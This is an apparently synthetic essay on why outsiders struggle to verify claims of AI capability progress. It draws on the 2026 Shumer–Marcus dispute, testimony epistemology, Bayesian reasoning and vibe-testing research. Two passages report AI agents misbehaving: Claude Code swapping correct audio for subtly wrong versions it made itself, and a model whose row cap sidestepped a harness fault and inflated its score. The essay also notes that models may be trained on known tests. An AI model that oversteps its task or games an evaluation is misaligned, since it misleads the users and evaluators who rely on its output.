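# Why capability trends in AI models are hard to verify for people who have not run the same experiments

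## What daily users see and others cannot check

New versions of AI models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude come out every few months. Daily users have often run thousands of trials on these models, which they use to judge how fast the models are improving. Hardly anyone else has seen those trials. An outsider can take the daily user's word, look up published test results, or try the models personally. Outsiders who try the models will probably run different trials from the ones that convinced the daily user.

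Capability here means what a model can do on a task with stated settings, tools and number of attempts. A capability trend is the change in capability from one model or date to another. Private evidence is anything one person or firm has observed about a model but others cannot inspect. In 2026, much of the public argument about AI concerned capability trends, for which a good deal of the evidence was private.

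### The dispute in 2026

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, posted on X about what he called a growing gap in understanding of AI capability. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reported the post as part of a split between "power users" and doubters. Karpathy gave two reasons for the gap. Many people had tried a free or outdated version of ChatGPT and formed a fixed opinion of AI from it, and the steepest gains had come in programming and other technical work, which most people never ask a model to do.

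He traced the unevenness to how companies train models, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer and longtime blogger. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when it succeeds at a task, so the company needs a reliable way to recognise success. Tests give code a clear pass or fail, but nobody can score an essay that clearly. Technical work is also worth more to business customers, and companies put most of their people on it. This would explain why ChatGPT's voice mode can get a silly question wrong on the same day that Codex, OpenAI's paid coding tool, spends an hour restructuring a whole code base.

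The point about free versions applies to most ChatGPT users. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* gives the share in its title, and Michigan Public (2026) reported about 50 million subscribers in June, which is consistent. Neither figure measures how many of the rest judge AI progress from a free chat. The point about technical work means that someone who does not program could pay for the best model, use it every day, and still miss most of the improvement, so they would have to take programmers' word for it.

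Lovely (2025) had already made this argument in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, claiming that most people would not notice gains in graduate-level science or software engineering. But Lovely based the claim largely on published scores that readers could look up, such as those on a test of fixing real software bugs, which rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published "Something Big Is Happening", an essay based on his own use of AI models. It had more than 80 million views on X, according to *The AI panic ignores something important* (Olson, 2026). In the version Fortune printed, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), he wrote that he no longer did the technical work of his job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product. The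 model had written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and fixed what was wrong. When he tested the result, it was "usually perfect". A couple of months earlier, he had still been guiding and correcting the model as it worked. Shumer declared the debate about whether models were improving to be over. He wrote that those who still disagreed either had not used current models, had an incentive to play them down, or were relying on experience from 2024. He did not account for people who use current models daily and see little change.

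Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims made for language models, replied within days in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. He objected that Shumer gave no data for the claim that the newest systems write whole complex apps without error. He also pointed out that Shumer cited the research organisation METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, without mentioning that METR's criterion is success half the time. Marcus contrasted Shumer's experience with that of other users, including Kelsey Piper, a journalist he describes as often optimistic about AI. Piper had found Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once replaced correct recordings of English speech sounds in her app with subtly wrong ones it had made itself.

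Marcus is right about the missing data, and the 50% criterion matters a lot to anyone thinking of leaving a model to work alone for four hours. But his reply also depends on private evidence. He concedes that something has changed in recent systems, and he supports both this concession and the warning attached to it with a text message from an unnamed friend, a good coder, who found that a bare description now "sometimes" produced the right answer. Other critics hardly dispute the capability. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, grant that AI completes complex tasks at record speed and attack Shumer's comparison with the Covid pandemic. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, comes closest to the problem of verification when he calls Shumer's evidence almost entirely personal.

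However, Dean Valentine, whose company uses models to look for security flaws, reported in 2025 that new releases had done little to advance his work. Daily users can therefore disagree about progress, so an outsider cannot settle the question by deferring to whoever uses the models most.

### What a product name covers

Some of the disagreement comes from people using one name for different things. ChatGPT is a product that runs on several models, and each model comes in versions that differ in age and size. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) described three that OpenAI released together in July 2026: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a compromise between speed and power; and Luna, built for speed. Paying users could also set the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Higher effort takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance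 faster.

The combination of model and reasoning effort that a user gets depends on the plan and the month. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that free accounts in August 2026 had only Luna, with a single reasoning mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for October warned that some paying subscribers might find GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort in a default preset where others had GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Two colleagues on the same plan could therefore choose the same preset and test different models. Few people may notice, since users had largely ignored the menu for choosing a model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*.

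Karpathy's voice-mode example involves the same confusion. As Willison observed, people reasonably expect the AI they can talk to will be the company's best, but in April 2026 OpenAI's voice mode ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, which dated from 2024. The example is now out of date, because since September 2026 OpenAI has let voice mode pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, within the limits of the user's plan.

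Shumer's claim that the free product was "over a year behind" the paid one looks overstated. FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026), a third-party guide and not a strong source, lists GPT-5.2 Instant as the free users' model after changes that same February. GPT-5.2 was the model Shumer told his readers to pay for. If the guide is correct, the free product by then mainly lacked the paid one's reasoning effort and higher usage limits.

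A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and feeds results back to it. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* notes that two products built on one model can feel completely different because their harnesses are designed differently. Researchers measure the effect with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare many models.

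Estimates of how much the harness affects a model's score differ. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested three models on 350 programming problems in each of seven harnesses, and for one of them, Qwen 3.6-flash, the choice of harness changed the share of problems solved by as much as 24.3 percentage points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found an average difference of only 0.2 points between Claude Code and a much sparser harness across four models. On a smaller set of hard tasks, where chance also plays a larger part, its differences for individual models ranged from −14 to +9 points. These results conflict less than they appear to, because a harness can help one model and hurt another, and averaging over models cancels the two effects. In *ShellBench* (2026), for example, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 53.2% of tasks in Claude Code, 8.2 points below its mean over five harnesses, although other harnesses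 in the study shifted scores much less. A daily user works with a particular model in a particular harness, so a small average difference is little help in judging that user's report.

### Why the evidence stays private

Much of what daily users see is never recorded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, calls each attempt at a task a trial and the complete record of an attempt a transcript. People who run a benchmark count the trials and can keep the transcripts. People at work may have a chat history, but they rarely keep a list of what they tried, how often they tried it and what failed. Shumer's "usually perfect" is a claim about frequency, so checking it would require the number of apps he asked for and the number that came out right. His essay gives neither number, and it doesn't include the code or a log of the session. His comparison with a couple of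 months earlier relies on memory.

Other evidence is recorded but confidential. Shumer describes the managing partner of a large law firm who uses AI for hours every day and finds it significantly more capable for his work every couple of months. He is well placed to judge this trend, but the proof would be in his clients' contracts and legal advice, and Shumer does not name him. Unpublished code and patient files raise the same difficulty. Chilson and Frazier mention researchers at Dartmouth Health who use AI to pick out the most urgent of thousands of patient messages. Checking whether the model picks well requires reading those messages. Someone with permission could examine records like these, whereas there may be nothing left to examine from Shumer's Monday.

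Differences in skill are the hardest obstacle to verification, because they would remain even if users published everything. Axios reports that Anthropic's economic research of March 2026 found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. Part of that may be a selection effect, since people whose early attempts go badly may stop before they become experienced, but part of it is surely learning. Karpathy has described spending 16 hours a day directing groups of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. He could publish his instructions, but it would be much harder to write down how he divides a job among agents or what makes him suspect that one has gone wrong.

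An outsider who tries the same job and fails therefore cannot tell whether the model is unable to do it or they were unable to get the model to do it. Shumer advises readers whose first attempt disappoints to rephrase, add context and try again. This is sensible advice for a user but a dangerous rule of evidence, because any failure can then be blamed on not trying hard enough, and no number of failures would count against the claim that the model can do the job.

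### A level and a trend

"This model can build a working app from a page of instructions" is a claim about capability at one date. An outsider with a subscription can roughly test it if the claim comes with its conditions. The number of attempts matters more than people tend to expect. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a model that succeeds at a task in 75% of trials. The chance that it succeeds three times out of three is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that it succeeds at least once in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A user who keeps the best of three attempts and a user who needs all three to work will therefore give opposite but truthful accounts of the same model. This could explain some of the difference between Shumer's "usually" and the "sometimes" of Marcus's friend.

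A claim about a trend requires comparing results on the same task, judged in the same way, at two dates. Daily work seldom provides such a comparison. As models improve, people give them harder jobs, so a user's success rate can stay flat while capability rises. Users' standards also change, so a result that delighted someone one year may irritate them the next. Felt and measured gains can even go in opposite directions, as Marcus noted of a METR experiment on programmers.

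In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Karpathy's view that AI agents were promising but far from reliable. By March 2026 he had stopped writing code by hand, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026). The same expert made both judgements, and his earlier scepticism makes it less likely that the later one was mere enthusiasm, so they are good evidence that something changed for him. But over those months the models and harnesses changed and he gained much more practice, so his two statements don't show how much each contributed.

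Even a deliberate comparison can overstate how much a newer model has improved. Arize, a company that sells software for testing AI systems, recounts how an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra saw a newer model beat an older one by a margin large enough to report to the company's researchers. Before reporting it, he read the transcripts. The newer model tended to cap the number of rows it requested from a database, and the cap happened to avoid a fault in the harness. Once he fixed the fault, much of the improvement disappeared. He could find this out because he had transcripts from both models and could run the test again. A daily user who remembers that the old model "kept getting stuck" has no transcripts to check and no test to rerun.

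Chance also makes trends hard to verify, and it affects an estimate of a trend more than an estimate of one model's ability because a trend combines the errors of two measurements. Suppose a user gives an older model 20 tasks and it completes 12, then gives a newer one 20 different tasks of the same general kind and it completes 15. The apparent gain is 15 percentage points, but its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.75 × 0.25/20), or also about 15 points. The user will probably feel that the new model is better, and may be right, but these results don't establish it. Giving both models the same 20 tasks would usually reduce the error, because the two sets would no longer differ in difficulty.

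That remedy requires the older model to still be available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and older models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to FreeAcademy, two days after Fortune printed Shumer's essay. An outsider who read the essay that weekend and wanted to repeat his comparison could have subscribed and tried the new models. For the older models, anyone limited to ChatGPT would have needed answers that somebody had saved, along with the exact request and settings that produced them.

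## What a report is worth to someone who cannot repeat the test

Someone who cannot rerun Shumer's comparison has only his report as evidence. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony, and they have disagreed since the eighteenth century about when a listener should accept it.

### Earned trust and default trust

David Hume thought that people should trust reports only as far as experience has shown such reports to be reliable. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes him as saying that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. Philosophers call Hume's position reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes global reductionists, who ask for reasons to think that people in general tell the truth, from local reductionists,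 who ask for reasons to think that a particular speaker is reliable on a particular subject and occasion.

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, took the opposite view. He thought that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, so a listener may accept a report unless there is reason to doubt it, much as people accept what they see. C. A. J. Coady defended a similar view in 1992. He argued that nobody could carry out the check that global reductionists want, because people have personally confirmed very little of what they have heard about history or medicine, and checking one person's report usually means relying on someone else's.

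Both sides struggle to explain some cases. If trust is the default, a reader who knows nothing about an anonymous blogger seems entitled to believe whatever the blogger writes. If listeners must have evidence that a speaker is reliable, a visitor to a foreign city seems to have no right to believe a stranger who says the hotel is three blocks away.

Readers have less reason to trust a stranger's post about a new model than a visitor has to trust a local's directions to a hotel. The local knows the street and rarely gains by lying, and the visitor will soon find out whether the hotel is there. Someone posting about a model may want attention or may have misjudged what the model did, and most readers will never find out. It still seems reasonable to trust, by default, what the person says they did and saw, such as Shumer's account of coming back to a finished app. That trust gives much less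 support to his conclusion that the debate about progress is over, which he inferred from what he saw.

Default trust also stops helping when two speakers contradict each other. Shumer reported a leap, while Valentine reported that new releases had done little for his work. If they mean the same thing by progress, a reader can't believe both, and even a follower of Reid needs evidence about the speakers.

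### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two people who both claim expertise and disagree. He argues that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reason to think they are good, in reply to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's reliance on an expert as blind. Goldman considers five sources of evidence for this: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

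Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which a novice can. Marcus's point that METR's criterion is success half the time is exoteric, since anyone can look it up. Even a reader who has never programmed can therefore treat Shumer's omission of it as evidence that he was not careful. The same reader cannot judge whether the code in Shumer's apps was any good, so that question is esoteric. Goldman allows that a novice can also learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, that is some sign that the first has greater expertise, though a polished debater can give the same impression. The sign is weaker in an exchange of posts, because writers choose which objections to answer and many daily users never reply.

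Credentials help less here than in medicine, because no institution certifies people as judges of model progress. Karpathy's career is good evidence that he understands how companies train models, but weaker evidence that he can tell whether the model or his own technique has improved. A senior researcher at an AI company may also spend less time working with current agents than a programmer with no title who uses them all day.

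Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Shumer runs an AI company, and AI companies that publish figures on their own productivity have a more obvious commercial motive. But Marcus has a long public record as a critic to protect, so a reader who discounts Shumer for his interests should probably discount Marcus somewhat too. Goldman is more worried about biases that run through a whole field. Practitioners who compete for funding may all overstate their results to outsiders, in which case a novice who checks whether they agree will only find the same bias again.

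Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence, because a novice who cannot judge an expert's claim when it is made can sometimes check it later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. Similarly, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can see that the mechanic's repair worked. Claims about what a model can build can often be checked in the same way. Once a user publishes an app the model built, people who can't read its code can still click through it.

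Outsiders may never be able to verify a claim about a trend, because the company may withdraw the older model before anyone checks the comparison. A good track record can also be easy to acquire, since someone who calls every release a breakthrough will have been right about each real one. The record is only informative if it includes the minor releases and what the person said about them at the time.

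### How far ten reports should move a reader

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let H be the claim that a new release is a real advance. The odds on H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The rule says:

odds on H after a report = odds on H before it × P(report | H) / P(report | not H)

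Here P(report | H) is the probability of getting the report if H is true. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the report is if H is true than if H is false.

Suppose a reader thinks a release is 50% likely to be a real advance, and a typical daily user would praise it with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.6 if it is not. (These numbers are invented, but a minor release can easily impress users, for instance because their first task happened to suit it.) The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the user's praise raises the odds to 1.5 to 1 and the reader's belief to 60%. The increase is small even if the user is honest and skilled, because such a user would probably have praised the release even if it were not a real advance.

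Ten independent reports of this kind are much stronger evidence than one. Each multiplies the odds by 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, which takes a reader from even odds to about 98% confidence that the release is a real advance. The reports are independent if, once you know whether the release is a real advance, learning one user's verdict doesn't help you predict another's.

Ten repetitions of one viral post leave the reader at 60%. Goldman proves this for two people, X and Y. Writing X for "X praises the release" and Y for "Y praises the release", the likelihood ratio for both reports together is:

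P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

If Y repeats whatever X posts, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and Y's report adds no evidence. Goldman adds that the fraction is still 1 if Y repeats only 80% or 40% of X's posts, so long as Y is no more likely to repeat a true post than a false one. People who shared Shumer's essay because they enjoyed it therefore gave their readers no extra reason to believe it. Readers did get an extra reason from anyone who tried the model first and would have kept quiet if it had failed.

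Most real cases fall in between. Suppose nine people read an enthusiastic post and then try the model themselves, expecting to be impressed. They praise it with probability 0.9 if it is a real advance and 0.85 if it is not. The post and these nine reports together give odds of 1.5 × (0.9/0.85)⁹, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 72% that the advance is real. Although all nine people ran real trials, their combined praise shifts the odds less than praise from one sceptic might.

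Reports from daily users of AI often seem not to be independent, because many of these users will have watched the same launch video or copied the same prompts before forming a view. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman, roughly, that we assume reports are independent unless there is some sign that they are not. Goldman rejected this default because people working in the same field very often share influences.

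The likelihood ratio also depends on who is speaking. If a sceptic would praise a real advance with probability 0.5 and a minor release with probability 0.1, the sceptic's praise has a likelihood ratio of 5 and would by itself raise a reader's confidence that the advance is real from 50% to 83%. This is why Marcus's concession that something had changed in recent systems is stronger evidence than the same statement from an enthusiast. To estimate these probabilities for a real person, a reader would need to know how that person reacted to earlier releases, including the disappointing ones.

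### When only impressed users post

Honest, independent reports can still mislead readers who see only the favourable ones. With the first set of probabilities, a user is unimpressed with probability 0.1 if the release is a real advance and 0.4 if it is not. An unfavourable verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which lowers a reader's probability that the advance is real from 50% to 20%. It takes more than three favourable verdicts to cancel one unfavourable one.

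Suppose 20 people try the release, of whom 15 are impressed and five are not. If all 20 report, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5¹⁵ × 0.25⁵, or about 0.43, and the reader's belief should fall to 30%. Approval from three-quarters of users counts against the release because, under these assumptions, a real advance would leave only about two of the 20 unimpressed, and five would be unusual.

Now suppose the five unimpressed users say nothing. A reader who thinks the 15 posts are all the evidence will calculate odds of 1.5¹⁵, about 438 to 1, and be 99.8% sure of the claim. The same reader would have doubted it if those five had also posted, though the trials are the same and nobody has lied.

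A reader who knew that 20 people had tried the release, and that unimpressed users stay silent, could infer the five missing verdicts and get back to 30%. On social media, nobody knows how many people tried it. ChatGPT has so many users that even a minor release would impress enough of them to produce 15 enthusiastic posts. The likelihood ratio of seeing those posts is then close to 1, so the reader should stay at about 50%. Complaints have the same problem if only disappointed users post.

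More enthusiastic posts will not fix this. One user who reports on every release, whether or not it impressed them, may be more informative than many posts of praise.

### Why honest people can go on disagreeing

Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that, under certain conditions, Shumer and Valentine would have to reach agreement if both were honest and told each other what they think. A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before seeing their own evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann's theorem says that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal.

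Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50% on whether a release is a real advance, and each runs trials that the other never sees. Ann's trials favour the claim by 4 to 1, so she announces 80%. Ben knows that she started at 50%, so he can work back to the 4 to 1. His own trials went against the claim by 2 to 1. If the two sets of trials are independent, he multiplies 4 by ½, gets odds of 2 to 1, and announces 67%. Ann can now work out what Ben's trials showed, and she moves to 67% as well. Cowen and Hanson, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

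The LessWrong Wiki's *Aumann's agreement theorem* lists the theorem's assumptions: both people must be genuine Bayesians, with common priors and common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. All of these fail in the dispute about AI progress, and the lack of common priors matters most. If Ben does not know where Ann started, her 80% could mean that she began at 50% and saw strong evidence, or that she began at 80% and learned nothing from her trials. Readers of Shumer and Marcus are in Ben's position, since the two men plainly began with different expectations of language models.

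The common knowledge condition is not met because people post verdicts such as "usually perfect" instead of probabilities, and often have not read the people who disagree with them. Daily users also tend to fall short as Bayesians, since few can keep a fair mental tally of several hundred trials, and they will probably remember a spectacular success longer than an ordinary failure. The theorem also concerns a single event, but two users who argue about whether a release is "a real advance" may have different tasks in mind.

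So a lasting disagreement doesn't show that either side is dishonest. The theorem is still somewhat useful as a guide to what people should tell each other. A reader can separate the user's starting opinion from the evidence in "I expected little, and it did 12 of the 15 jobs I gave it", but not in "It's astonishing".

### Insight that nobody can pass on

Some disagreements persist even after both sides have fully explained their reasoning. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?*, van Inwagen discusses one of his own. He believed that free will is incompatible with determinism. David Lewis, whom he considered a formidable philosopher, understood every argument van Inwagen could offer and still rejected the conclusion. Van Inwagen remained confident that he was right. His best guess was that he was justified by some philosophical insight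 that Lewis lacked and that he did not know how to communicate.

Daily users make a similar appeal when they say that understanding how good a model is takes weeks of working with it. Some of what they have learned may be hard to put into words. But much private evidence is private only because it is confidential, like the contracts of the law-firm partner Shumer describes, and van Inwagen himself notes that private experiences and memories may be possible to communicate.

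*Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that van Inwagen is most sure of the point in dispute, that something must justify him. Van Inwagen himself asks: if evidence can include insight that can't be communicated, how can anyone be sure that religious believers don't have it? A daily user who appeals to a feel for the models faces the same difficulty, because Valentine could say that long experience has given him a feel for when a model merely looks better.

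In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman considers what two people should believe when each has private evidence. Two people with equally good eyesight look out of a window. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and the other seems to see nobody. Before they speak, each is reasonable in believing what they see. After they talk, Feldman argues, both should suspend judgement, because neither has any reason to think the other's eyes are at fault. His principle is that "evidence of evidence is evidence". Someone who learns that an equally capable person has evidence against a claim now has some evidence against it too, even without seeing what that person saw. To keep believing the claim, they need a reason to think the other person's evidence is worse, beyond the fact that it isn't their own.

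*Reasonable Disagreement*, also on Overcoming Bias, defends van Inwagen by arguing that nothing philosophers can communicate to each other adequately explains why they disagree, so something incommunicable must explain it. This defence is weak when applied to disagreements about AI models. Differences in plan, reasoning effort, harness and task could explain much of the disagreement, and users can state all of them in a few lines. Until they do, there is no need to suppose that anyone has a special insight.

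Feldman's example also differs from the AI case because there is only one quad, and the dean is either on it or not. Shumer was building apps and Valentine was looking for security flaws, so both could be right about what they saw. Feldman's argument applies when two equally capable users disagree about the same model on the same kind of work. An outsider who knows only that much should favor neither. If the outsider then learns that the disappointed user was on a free plan with a smaller model, this is the kind of reason Feldman requires for favoring the other user, and the outsider can check it without special experience with the models.

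### When a repetition fails

Readers who doubt a report can try the model themselves, but the work of the sociologist Harry Collins suggests that a failed attempt may settle less than they would hope. In the early 1970s Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. He found no team that had succeeded from written descriptions alone. The successful teams had all been in touch with people who had already built one, and who passed on know-how that they had not written down and sometimes did not realise they had. Even so, everyone could tell whether a laser worked, because the beam was strong enough to make concrete smoke, so a team whose laser did nothing knew that the fault was its own.

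Collins's other case was less clear. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. His detectors were heavy aluminium bars designed to vibrate when a wave passed. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing, which could mean either that Weber was wrong or that their detectors were worse than his. To judge whether a detector was good, physicists had to know whether it gave the right result. That depended on whether waves of that strength were reaching the Earth, and they needed a good detector to find out. In *Changing Order* (1985) Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He argued that experimental results alone could not have ended the dispute, and that physicists ended it partly by judging one another's competence and credibility.

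A sceptic who gets poor results from a model can be in either position. If someone has published a full record of the model doing the job, the case resembles the laser. The model can do the job at least sometimes, so the sceptic's failure is due to technique, settings or luck. If all the successes are private, the case resembles Weber's. Enthusiasts will say that the sceptic used the model badly, and the sceptic will say that they misjudged its work. One recorded success is enough to show that a model can do something, but failures are weak evidence that it can't unless there is an independent check on the people who failed.

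Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of physics, argued in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that Weber's critics did have such a check. They calibrated their detectors by feeding small, known pulses of energy into the bars and confirming that the detectors registered them. Their way of processing the signal picked out these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might not look like the pulses, so some critics also applied his method to their own data, and they still found no waves. The critics also found mistakes in Weber's work. He had reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another laboratory's, but the two laboratories had recorded their times in different time zones, and the signals were actually about four hours apart.

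The sceptic can do something similar by first giving the model tasks that others have recorded it completing, under the same settings. Bayes' rule shows how this makes the sceptic's report more informative. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a disputed task, then hears that the sceptic tried it once and failed. If the model can't do the task, the attempt was certain to fail. If it can, the chance of failure depends on the sceptic's skill. For an untested sceptic, that chance might be 50%, and the outsider's estimate should fall to 33%. For a sceptic who has just succeeded on nine out of ten known tasks, it might be 10%, and the estimate should fall to 9%. If the sceptic does badly on the known tasks, something is wrong with the set-up or the instructions, and failure on the disputed task is only weak evidence that the model can't do it.

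The same reasoning makes it harder for enthusiasts to excuse failures. If a plain description of an app is enough, as Shumer claimed, ordinary users should usually succeed too, so their failures are stronger evidence against his claim than they would be if the method required skill.

Franklin did not persuade Collins, who pointed out that calibration assumes the known signal is enough like the unknown one. Weber's critics could use physical theory to say what a gravitational wave should do to a bar, but no comparable theory explains which tasks are alike for a language model. A sceptic might do well on ten short programming problems and still lack the skill to divide a week's work among several agents, which could be the skill the claim depends on. Franklin's method therefore works best when the known jobs closely resemble the disputed one and the enthusiast has agreed beforehand that success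 on them shows enough skill. Having an experienced user run tasks that the sceptic supplies avoids the question of the sceptic's skill.

Enthusiasts' judgment needs testing too. Weber's four-hour mistake shows that an experimenter can find signals where there are none, and a daily user can likewise accept work that is wrong. Someone with a poorer ear than Piper's might not have noticed that speech sounds in her app were wrong, and might have counted the app as a success. One could test for this by giving users finished work with known errors and counting how many they find.

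Calibration could also help show how much of an apparent trend comes from better models and how much from a more practised user. Suppose someone completed eight of 20 jobs with an older model last year and completes 14 of them with a new one today. If they can still run the older model in the same harness, they can try the 20 jobs with it again. If they now complete 12, most of the apparent improvement probably came from the user.

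## How users test models on their own tasks

When a new model comes out, people usually try a few requests from their own work and form an impression, which is less work than rerunning 20 old jobs on two models. This is called vibe-testing, an informal evaluation in which users choose both the prompts and the standard for judging the answers.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about how they test models. It found that 82% had vibe-tested a model, most often by trying tasks from their own work or by comparing two models' answers side by side. When asked how they judged an answer, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well it fitted into their work. Most (86%) had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

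The volunteers came from social media, 92% of them used AI every day, and only 6% had no technical background, so these percentages describe enthusiasts. People who answer a call about testing models have probably tested more of them than average. The 86% also includes anyone who had ever used at least one model that seemed better or worse than its benchmark scores, so the figure could be high even if benchmarks were usually a good guide.

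Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used two AI models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out the individual tests, then corrected the results by hand. The testers' prompts varied in the kind of task, its difficulty, how much background they supplied and how much they left vague. When judging answers, some testers wanted clear explanations, while others cared about tone or how much effort an answer took to read.

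An outsider who reads that a new model is "much better" therefore needs to know what the tester asked and what would have counted as a good answer. The 40 comparisons give more of this information than most posts do, because the researchers only accepted those that named the models and described at least one prompt or task.

### An experiment with simulated users

Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether these choices can change which model wins. They took 100 short programming problems from a benchmark called MBPP+ and invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, each with a list of priorities. An AI model rewrote every problem the way each user might have put it. Two competing models answered, and AI judges compared the answers according to that user's priorities, but if only one answer passed the benchmark's own tests, it won automatically. As a control, the researchers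 also reworded the problems in neutral ways unrelated to the user.

One of the contests set GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, against GPT-4o from 2024. GPT-5.1 won this often:

| Prompt | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| Rewritten for the user | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |
| Neutral rewording | 8% | 19% | 70% | 95% |

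The original prompts were the same for all four users, so the difference between 9% and 88% in the top row comes almost entirely from the standard of judgement. A beginner who tried the benchmark's own prompts would have reported that OpenAI's models had become worse since 2024, while an advanced developer would have reported a large improvement. In the beginner's column, only the prompt changes. Rewriting the prompts for the beginner raised GPT-5.1's share from 9% to 94%, while neutral rewording gave 8%.

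The researchers offer an explanation based on a similar contest between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while the small model explained things like a tutor. Beginners would prefer the small model unless their prompt made clear that they wanted an explanation, which GPT-5.1 could also give. But rewriting the prompts did not always help GPT-5.1. With the advanced developer, its share against the small model fell from 91% to 58%.

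This experiment shows that preferences can reverse, but it is weak evidence of how often they reverse among real people. The researchers invented the four users. GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts and was also one of the judges and one of the models being compared, although the results were mostly similar when another model did the rewriting. Six graduate students checked 32 of the comparisons. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but agreement was low on the eight comparisons that used rewritten prompts. The claim that rewriting changes the winner therefore depends on AI judgments that this human check did not confirm.

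If style matters this much, a company could create an apparent capability trend by changing how a model talks to users. *A Bear Case*, a 2025 essay by Thane Ruthenis, argues that a more appealing personality can make a model feel smarter. Ruthenis suspects this explains most of the affection for an October 2024 update to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though that is a guess about other people's reactions. Ruthenis also admits to having been impressed at first by AI research summaries that turned out to be mostly poor. Anyone can guard against the problem by deciding in advance what a correct answer must contain.

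### Keeping a test the same

Some users make vibe-testing more disciplined by keeping a personal test set, a fixed list of tasks with a rule for passing, which they run on each new model. This keeps them from giving the new model harder tasks than the old one, or raising their standards without noticing. But the list goes out of date. A set that distinguished between models in 2024 may be so easy for 2026 models that they all pass every task.

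Since October 2024, Simon Willison has tested new models on the same task, writing code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes shapes in text. He publishes the drawings, so readers can compare a new model with one that its maker has since withdrawn. But he started the test partly as a joke and judges the drawings by eye, and skill at drawing pelicans may have little to do with the work people use models for.

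Willison's joke test, which asks a model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, became well known enough that Google showed one in the keynote of its developer conference in May 2025. A company could train a model on the task to please Willison's readers, and even a company with no such plan will collect examples and discussions of the test when it gathers training data from the web. Willison's remedy is to ask for other animals on other vehicles. If a model draws the pelican very well but draws a walrus on a scooter very badly, its training data probably included examples of the pelican task.

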